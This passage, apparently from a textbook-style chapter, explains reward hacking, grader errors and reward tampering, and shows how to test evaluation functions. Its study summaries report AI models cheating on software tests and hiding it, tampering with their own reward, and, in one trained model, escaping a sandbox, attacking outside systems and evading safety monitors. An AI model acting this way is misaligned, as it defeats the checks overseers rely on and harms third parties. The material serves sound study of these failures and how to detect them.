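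A simpler penalty had a similar drawback in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), where agents could grant each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. Penalising the harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

Other methods do not change the score. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model think through possible safety constraints before it acts, then search for actions that satisfy them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* also tested automatic checks that showed agents the errors their earlier edits had caused. With this feedback, agents could keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do so.

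## When agents pursue the score instead of the goal

An agent can earn a high score and still fail its designer for three different reasons. With the delivery robot, they might look like this:

- An objective is missing. Nobody scores wear on the floors, so the robot takes fast routes that ruin them.
- The grader makes mistakes. A camera counts a parcel as delivered if it can see the parcel near the desk, so the robot drops parcels wherever the camera is pointing.
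- The agent can affect the grading. The robot has access to the delivery log, so it marks parcels as delivered while they are still in the lobby.

Each fault needs its own repair: a score for floor wear, a better camera or a locked log. The boundaries between the faults aren't sharp, though. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a reward could in principle penalise every kind of tampering, provided the state records it. A robot that falsifies its log is then exploiting an omission in the reward, just as a robot that wears down the floor is.

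### What happens to an objective nobody scores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a robot whose objective omits some of what people care about. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point raising one means lowering another. The robot maximizes a proxy score that covers only some of the attributes. If this process settles, every unscored attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise a scored one.

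Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts out diverse and healthy but earns little:

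| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true total rises and then falls below its starting point. A designer who checked only partway through would conclude that the proxy was working well.

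In this example, the damage stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. In the general model, an unscored attribute can keep falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people's utility can then drop below any level, whichever optimisation method the robot uses. This holds under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall far enough for the losses to outweigh the gains. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. If speed and intact floors always took the same resources and people always valued them equally, the robot could trade one for the other for ever without making anyone worse off.

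The theorem also assumes that increasing any scored attribute always raises the proxy. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that has a target range for each attribute and gains nothing by exceeding it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unscored attribute exactly as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. The side-effect penalties in the last section are meant to achieve this, but it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

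The other remedy is for people to keep revising the proxy. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy much of something unscored for a tiny gain before anyone could react, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Revision works better if the robot gives up unscored attributes only to gain on scored ones. People can then score whatever they currently value most per unit of resources, so that small changes are sure to help, and revise the proxy before the robot goes too far. The robot must work slowly enough for them to keep up, and it must not interfere with the revisions.

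Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, people score only the attributes that are worth most and least per unit of resources, and the robot holds everything else fixed. In the example, the system would trade diversity for revenue until both reached 5, then well-being for engagement until both reached 5, for the maximum total of 20. But this requires people to know at every step how much a little more well-being is worth, and well-being was left out partly because it is hard to measure.

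More training doesn't give an agent the objective missing from its score, either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models of up to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds designed to test safety. Reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures, and neither did larger models, finer credit assignment, different prompts or a longer record of past moves. The theory would suggest this result, since such changes help an agent raise its score, which is only a proxy for the goal.

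### Simplified rewards are rarely safe

A designer might still hope that leaving out minor details does no harm. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J is the expected return. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is what the designer wants, then switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the result worse. A pair of rewards is *unhackable* if this can never happen.

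Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of each room | Value in the proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it prefers the attic to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

Roughly speaking, omissions are harmless if together they matter no more than the least important thing the proxy includes. The omitted kitchen meets this condition in the first row, but the omitted bedroom and kitchen together matter too much in the second.

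Even the safe cases stop being safe once the robot can act at random. In the first row, cleaning only the attic every day is worth 1 by either measure. Cleaning the kitchen every day and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic is worth 1.5 on average but scores only 0.5 on the proxy, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The same result holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. If the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, however, there is always some informative proxy that can't be hacked in this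 way.

This standard is perhaps too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable for undervaluing an excellent policy, even if training would never find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would give no credit for doing so. Hackable rewards also don't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

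*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition of hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward when the agent follows that policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with a lower true reward than the base policy had. By this definition, a delivery robot that falls short of its potential isn't hacking as long as it does at least as well as the human couriers it replaced. Designers may be able to meet this standard, because *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the proxies its method repairs are not hackable in this looser sense.

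### Graders with exploitable mistakes

A grader can have the right objective and still give wrong scores. Random errors mislead an agent that picks the top score, as "Choosing when the scores contain errors" explained. A consistent error does more harm in training, because the agent gets the undeserved reward every time and learns to rely on the error.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless case at OpenAI. One of the company's reward models gave higher scores to text mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their writing to fine-tune new models, so several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. Skalse and colleagues mention an older case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model mistakenly rewarded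 it.

Mistakes in a grader can stay hidden for a long time. In some experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy reward, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. So early success is weak evidence that a grader is sound.

### Judging the future by today's scores or tomorrow's

*Reward tampering* means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They note that Everitt and colleagues modelled it in 2017 by distinguishing the corrupted reward an agent receives from the uncorrupted one.

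Whether an agent gains by tampering with its scoring program depends on which version of the program it uses to score future outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot expects an ordinary trip to score 8.5. It could instead change the program so that everything scores 100, then leave the parcel in the lobby, which the current program scores at 0.

- Judged by the present function, tampering is worth 0 and delivering is worth 8.5, so the robot delivers.
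- Judged by whichever function will then be in force, tampering is worth 100 and delivering is worth 8.5, so the robot tampers.

A planner that scores predicted outcomes with its stored evaluation function uses the current version, even for outcomes in which that function has been changed. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces whatever leads to the rewards the agent actually receives, so it favours tampering if the agent discovers how to tamper during training. MONA, described in the last section, weakens this incentive by ignoring rewards that arrive after the current step.

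Judging by the present function doesn't help if that function reads a camera image instead of the parcel's true location, because a photograph of the parcel in front of the lens would already score well. It can also give the robot a reason to resist correction. If the designer plans to add a penalty for floor wear, the robot can predict that the penalty will make it deliver more slowly, and slower deliveries score lower under the present function.

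### How often current models try to game their graders

Published rates vary widely. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks released in November, reports on 2,912 attempts by fourteen models. Language models reviewed every attempt, and people checked each case that counted as an exploit. In 38 attempts, or 1.3%, the agent had pursued the score without doing the intended work. Eight of these earned some reward, but resetting those rewards to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The model with the highest exploit rate, 5.3%, was in the middle of the rankings.

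*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests tool-using agents, mostly models from 2025 and earlier. It found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) highlights the comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of only 0.6%. R1-Zero is a version of V3 with additional reinforcement learning, which suggests that the additional training encouraged exploits, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one set of tasks.

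Cheating barely affected the OWE-Bench results, but it can be much more common elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested and tried to hide it. METR normally summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considers none of these figures reliable.

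*EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such rates because they depend on whether the agent can inspect the tests, what counts as an exploit, and whether the study counts attempts, tasks or single actions. Detection is also incomplete. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to monitor its own evaluations for cheating, though none of them asked models to cheat. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

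### Does hacking lead to wider misconduct?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward-hack in its coding environments went on to misbehave on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic keeps those environments and its models' weights private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at UK AISI tried a similar experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters.

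The four models practised on hard programming problems whose tests they could cheat. In some runs, the prompt described the cheats and included an instruction not to use them. In others, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. All four learned to cheat in most of the runs where the prompt described the cheats, but only two did so from the documents alone.

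Misconduct beyond the cheating itself was uneven. Averaged over the tests, the misconduct rate was 4–6% in the worst runs with prompts and 6–13% in the runs where models learned to cheat from documents. Most of the misconduct in the runs with documents came from a single test, which measured whether a model would frame a colleague and had rates from 15% to 65%. Training on the documents also raised the misconduct rate of two models before they had cheated at all, an effect Anthropic hadn't found. Some of the misconduct may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than doing it.

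Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, removed both the hints and the documents. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding tasks, and both models discovered ways to cheat on their own. The models also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, though they often tried one idea and gave up. Scores on Anthropic's tests of misconduct stayed at about zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training as well.

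Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misconduct by telling a model, partway through training, that cheating was profoundly unsafe and unacceptable. The model soon went back to cheating, but its behaviour elsewhere hardly changed. The same two models do become broadly misaligned when they learn from written examples of bad conduct. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks without acquiring a general disposition. They caution that nearly all the tasks involved software, and that longer or better training might have produced something worse.

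In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, in one case after describing its target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward, and it tried to evade safety monitoring. The same model without this training never made an unauthorised attack.

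But when a test had no clear grader, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task.

| Study | Models | How they learned to cheat | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Hints in the prompt, or documents | Inconsistent, mostly on one or two tests |
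| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 | Discovered during training | About none |
| Qi and colleagues | Opus-sized Claude | 80 hackable production environments | Severe, but only where there was a grader to satisfy |

Yudelson and Ivanov's result conflicts less with Qi and colleagues' than it first seems to, because their models also misbehaved only where the reward was clear or easy to guess. The main difference is how persistently the models pursued the reward. The Opus-sized model kept going through long sequences of harmful actions, whereas the open models seldom searched hard for an exploit. The larger model may be more capable, or training in the production environments may produce more persistence.

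Real incidents give some support to this picture. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they would be scored. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

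### Measuring how much a model cares about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for *reward-seeking*, a broad tendency for a model to adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. A model can also hack out of a narrower habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

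Examples like this can't show how strong the tendency is, partly because models may distrust claims in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies on invented documents. For one copy, the documents indicated that graders reward a certain coding style and that some other authority, such as the user, wants the opposite. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. They then compared how often each copy used the style:

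grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that sided with the user would have a negative gap, because the user always wants the opposite of what the grader rewards.

Researchers measured the gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and found that it tended to grow as training progressed. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The model's beliefs about what graders reward had far more influence on whether it kept its promise late in training than early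 on.

As a check, the researchers applied the method to a version of GPT-OSS 120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, versus 33 for the original model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less. The o3 results come from an unreleased version of a 2025 model, so they show the direction in which reinforcement learning can push a model but are weak evidence of how strongly today's released models seek reward.

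### Should an agent aim at a grader's verdict?

Some researchers argue that nobody should build an agent whose purpose is to win a grader's approval. Suppose a dispatcher rates the delivery robot's plans. A robot built to deliver parcels and a robot built to earn high ratings may behave alike for months. But when the dispatcher overrates a bad plan, that plan achieves the second robot's purpose even though it fails the first's. The second robot therefore has a reason to search for plans that fool the dispatcher, whatever the ratings are meant to measure. A cleverer dispatcher makes the search harder but doesn't remove the reason for it, so the designer's resources go into both fooling the dispatcher and preventing it from being fooled.

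This argument applies only to agents whose final goal is a high rating. It doesn't apply to the use of grades during training, because rewards can shape an agent's behaviour without the agent caring about rewards. It also doesn't apply to a robot that rates a few plans and picks the best one as a means of getting parcels delivered.

Other researchers reply that an agent's own values can be wrong too. If the dispatcher keeps rewarding the robot during training for parcels that only look delivered on camera, the robot may come to value that appearance itself. It would then use all its ability to pursue the wrong goal, without intending to deceive anyone. To prevent this, the designer needs a grader that can tell real deliveries from apparent ones while the robot is learning, so the problem of building a good grader remains but arises earlier. These researchers add that a grader only has to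 be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors, which might be possible if the grader could examine the reasoning behind each plan and improve as the agent does.

Both sides expect trouble when a capable agent maximises its score from a weak grader that never improves, and both accept that bad rewards in training can produce bad values. They disagree about how much harm a small error does. The critics of graders expect slightly wrong values to do limited damage, because an agent that cares about deliveries isn't looking for cases where its idea of a delivery is wrong. They expect an agent that maximises ratings to favour the plans the grader overrates most. The other side replies that an agent avoids only what it regards as errors, so if its idea of a delivery is mistaken, it will see the worst cases as clever new ways of delivering. The two sides also disagree about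 whether anyone can build a grader that a very capable agent can't fool.

The o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can push a model towards seeking a good verdict from its grader even if nobody designed it to, so a designer can't avoid such agents just by deciding not to build them. Qi and colleagues' model shows how much harm such an agent can do when it has something to gain. But Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat without acquiring a strong general drive for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could also produce several motives close to reward-seeking, each with its own risks.

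There is evidence that training can also instil better values. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma, so this is encouraging for those who want agents to care about the goal itself. But training directly on cases like the test raised scores on that test without improving results on separate audits, so a designer who relied on the test alone would have misjudged what the model had learned.

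None of these studies compares two equally capable agents that learned from the same imperfect feedback, where one learned to pursue the goal and the other learned to pursue a high score from the grader. That comparison would show whether an error in an agent's values does less harm than an error in its grader.

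## Testing an evaluation function before relying on it

A designer can catch many faults in an evaluation function before an agent acts on it. Five tests cover most of them. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort, because a function that scores an obvious cheat above the intended behavior needs repair before anyone trains an agent on it.

### Rank some cases by hand

The designer writes down a few outcomes in order of preference, then checks whether the evaluation function gives the same order. For the delivery robot, the list might be:

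1. The parcel is on the right desk, on time.
2. The parcel is on the right desk, ten minutes late.
3. The parcel is still in the lobby, and the robot reports this.
4. The parcel is still in the lobby, and the robot has logged it as delivered.

The list should include every bad shortcut the designer knows about. The function fails the test if a shortcut scores as well as an honest result. A function that reads only the delivery log fails because it can't distinguish the last case from a real delivery.

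Benchmarks for reward models are large versions of this test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. One category instead checks for arbitrary preferences between correct answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should score about the same, and both should score well above any wrong answer.

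The best model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 averaged 76.5%.

A grader can also rank cases correctly for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The grader chose the better, more sympathetic reply, but it did so because that reply had bullet points. The paper measures how often graders give an unsound reason for a correct choice. The table shows results on pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, which are easier than the four-way choices.

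| Grader | Correct choices | Share of those with an unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 93.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 92.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 1.7% |
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and marked the graders, including itself, against them, which may have inflated its own result. A grader's stated reason may also not be what caused its choice. A more direct test is to remove the bullet points and see whether the grader's choice changes.

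### Change the settings slightly

Next, the designer varies the weights, scores and horizon by amounts too small to defend, and sees whether the agent's choice changes. Here is the lift tree, with most of the changes set at 10%:

| Change | Lift | Stairs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8 | Lift |
| The lift works 63% of the time, not 70% | 8.15 | 8 | Lift |
| A working lift scores 9, not 10 | 7.8 | 8 | Stairs |
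| Turning back scores 4.5, not 5 | 8.35 | 8 | Lift |
| The stairs score 8.8, not 8 | 8.5 | 8.8 | Stairs |
| The simulation stops at the lift door and values a broken lift at 2 | 7.6 | 8 | Stairs |
| Every score doubles | 17 | 16 | Lift |

Changing the units, as in the last row, should never affect the choice if the designer also converts any weights and thresholds. The other flips matter only if the options differ importantly. A flip between the lift and the stairs doesn't matter, because both are acceptable. But with a weighted sum of speed and safety, raising the weight on speed from 0.49 to 0.51 sends the robot through the crowded lobby instead of around the building. A designer who can't say which of those weights is right should choose between the routes on some other basis.

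Tests should also include small changes to the environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it picks C, the user's last choice. The paper also presents two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff. Both favour the same route when every move works, but only one favours a detour when the agent might slip.

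### Measure the distance to a trusted reward

If the designer has a trusted reward function, even one that takes a lot of resources to compute, they can compare the evaluation function with it directly, without training an agent. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the agent's preferences, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are almost equal but favour opposite behaviour.

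Gleave and colleagues' measure, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential-based shaping. It replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) − (average reward for leaving s) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − γ × (average reward overall)

The averages run over states and actions that the designer samples. A shaping bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) lowers the reward for leaving s by Φ(s), but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The next term cancels Φ(s′) in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves:

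distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping. It is about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

A small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward. Measured by the trusted reward R, it loses at most

16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

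compared with the best policy for R. Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of R, and K is larger if the chosen moves under-represent those the agent will make. K is at least 1, so the bound is informative only when the distance is small.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a simulated point has to get around a wall. An agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, using random moves | Distance, using random and expert moves | True return after training |
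|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The Mirage reward was designed to defeat the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the distance computed from them made the reward look nearly perfect, but the agent trained on it was the worst in the table. The test's reliability therefore depends on which moves are used to compute the distance.

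EPIC's distance also doesn't depend on how the environment works. Suppose pressing the lift button earns 10 if the lift works, which happens 70% of the time, and nothing otherwise. Replacing this with a flat reward of 7 leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, but EPIC would generally treat the two rewards as different. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by averaging each action's reward over its possible results, as well as removing shaping and scale. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

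STARC's guarantee is also broader. If the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance

where J₁ is the expected return under the first reward and U is a constant. This limits the loss from any change of policy that the second reward favours, and so the harm that reward hacking can do. There is a matching lower bound: some such change always loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. EPIC has no bounds of this form. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

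A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards. The true distance is zero, but sampling noise can only push the estimate up. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order, so in such environments the measure is better for ranking candidate rewards than for setting a pass mark.

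Outside benchmarks, a trusted reward rarely exists. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and putting more trust in the largest group that agrees. However, rewards that share a bias would also agree.

### Optimise harder and watch an independent score

In the fourth test, the agent pursues the score with increasing pressure while someone measures the results with a slower, more expensive method. In this invented example, the delivery robot generates several plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. Building staff then rate 100 trips at each level of pressure, which gives their average ratings a standard error of about 0.15.

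| Plans considered | Evaluation function's score | Staff rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 256 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

Going from 16 to 64 plans raises the function's score by 0.8, while the staff rating drops by 0.1. That drop could be chance, but the drop of 1.1 at 256 plans is too large for that. The designer should therefore limit the robot to 16 plans and have staff rate a fresh batch of trips at that level, because the current rating there, as the highest of five averages, is probably a little too high. To search more widely, the designer would have to find out what went wrong at 256 plans, repair the function and run the test again. If the staff rating had fallen from the first step, the function would have no usable range.

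The second judgement must not share the first one's mistakes, as another reward model trained on the same data might.

Two of the graders in the earlier table show why this test is worth running. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, and Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's unsound reasons, which give a model superficial features to exploit. They then trained new graders that earned a reward only if both the choice and the reason were right, and models trained with these graders did better. On one benchmark, the share of unsound reasons was 29.2% for a 14-billion-parameter grader trained this way, against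 46.9% for one trained on choices alone.

### What a benchmark score predicts

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance well in some uses but poorly in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each of a range of questions. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2.

They also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For this purpose, the benchmark helped only to rule out the weakest reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, as long as they suited the model being trained. When the reward model came from a different model family or had learned from different prompts, the results were much worse, and some of the highest scorers brought no improvement.

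Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true improvement from training with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

This is partly because some grading mistakes do no harm. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1, and the model writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on the true values makes the mediocre answer more and more likely, and the model can get stuck there for a very long time. If the grader wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, training moves directly toward the best one. Mistakes make little difference when they concern answers the model almost never writes, or answers that already score below its average. Shang and colleagues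 designed a measure of accuracy that discounts mistakes unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but never well.

The same effect can make partial credit backfire. In one experiment, a model had to follow two instructions at once. When it received half a point for each instruction and one was much easier at the start, it sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both. If the two were about equally hard, either reward worked.

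Other results vary. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for a particular user, the rank correlation was 0.26 for picking the best of several answers and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks had even lower correlations. But *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a reward model's accuracy and a robot's performance after training in simulated tasks. *RoboReward* measured accuracy on held-out recordings of simulated robot tasks, which may be why it was more informative than a general benchmark. A benchmark can help a designer choose which reward models to try, but the designer still has to test them with the actual agent to find out which one works.

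### Compare predictions with results

After deployment, the designer can compare the scores the agent predicted with those it achieved. Suppose the delivery robot presses the lift button on 400 trips, predicting an average score of 8.5, and achieves 8.0. The standard error of the achieved average is about 0.12, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the records show that the lift worked on 60% of trips instead of the predicted 70%, the world model's overestimate accounts for the gap, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the robot achieves its predicted 8.5 and people still complain, the predictions are accurate but the evaluation function is scoring outcomes wrongly. The designer can't use this comparison to check the scores of actions the robot never takes.

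Another model often judges a software agent's results. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests these judges on long computer tasks. The best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, the average of the share of successes it accepted and the share of failures it rejected. *OSReward* (2026) reports the two shares separately to show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Leniency is the greater danger in training because the agent can learn to produce failures that the judge accepts.

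Giving judges tools doesn't reliably improve their judgments. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 judged better with tools, but Qwen 3.6 27B judged worse. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for judges that work as agents.

Judges are especially bad at noticing side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested them on 292 recordings of web agents, using F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%. Language models that wrote out their verdicts scored 84–90% at noticing when an agent was repeating itself, but 27–34% at noticing unintended side effects. Only 19 of the recordings contained side effects, so the side-effect scores are uncertain.

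A judge's error rate can also change with the agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a judge based on GPT-4o accepted 4.7% of one agent's failed attempts and 17.9% of another's. If both agents succeeded 30% of the time, and the judge accepted the same share of each agent's successes, the second would still appear about 9 percentage points better. Designers therefore need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand whenever they change the agent.

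### Detecting reward hacking

An agent that cheats can pass a test that compares its predicted scores with its actual scores, because it gets the score it expected. To catch the cheating, someone has to look at how the agent got that score.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a set of 517 recordings of coding agents that covers 54 kinds of exploit. GPT-5.2, the best detector tested, caught 45% of the hacks when it judged each recording alone and 63% when it could compare recordings. Detectors did worse on hacks that depend on what the code means than on those visible in its form.

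Blatant cheating is easier to catch. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could edit the test files or hard-code the expected answers. A language model was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and adding hidden tests barely improved detection. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may just contain an honest bug.

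That paper also calculates a model's hacking rate as the share of its passing attempts that are cheats. If a model passes the visible tests in 20 of 100 attempts, and 10 of those passes are cheats, its rate is 50%. Dividing by all 100 attempts would give 10%, and a model that failed every attempt would score 0% and look honest.

Designers can plant loopholes in a task and automatically record whether an agent uses them, so they don't have to rely on a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for 89 coding tasks. Such tests reliably detect the planted hacks, but not hacks the designers didn't anticipate.

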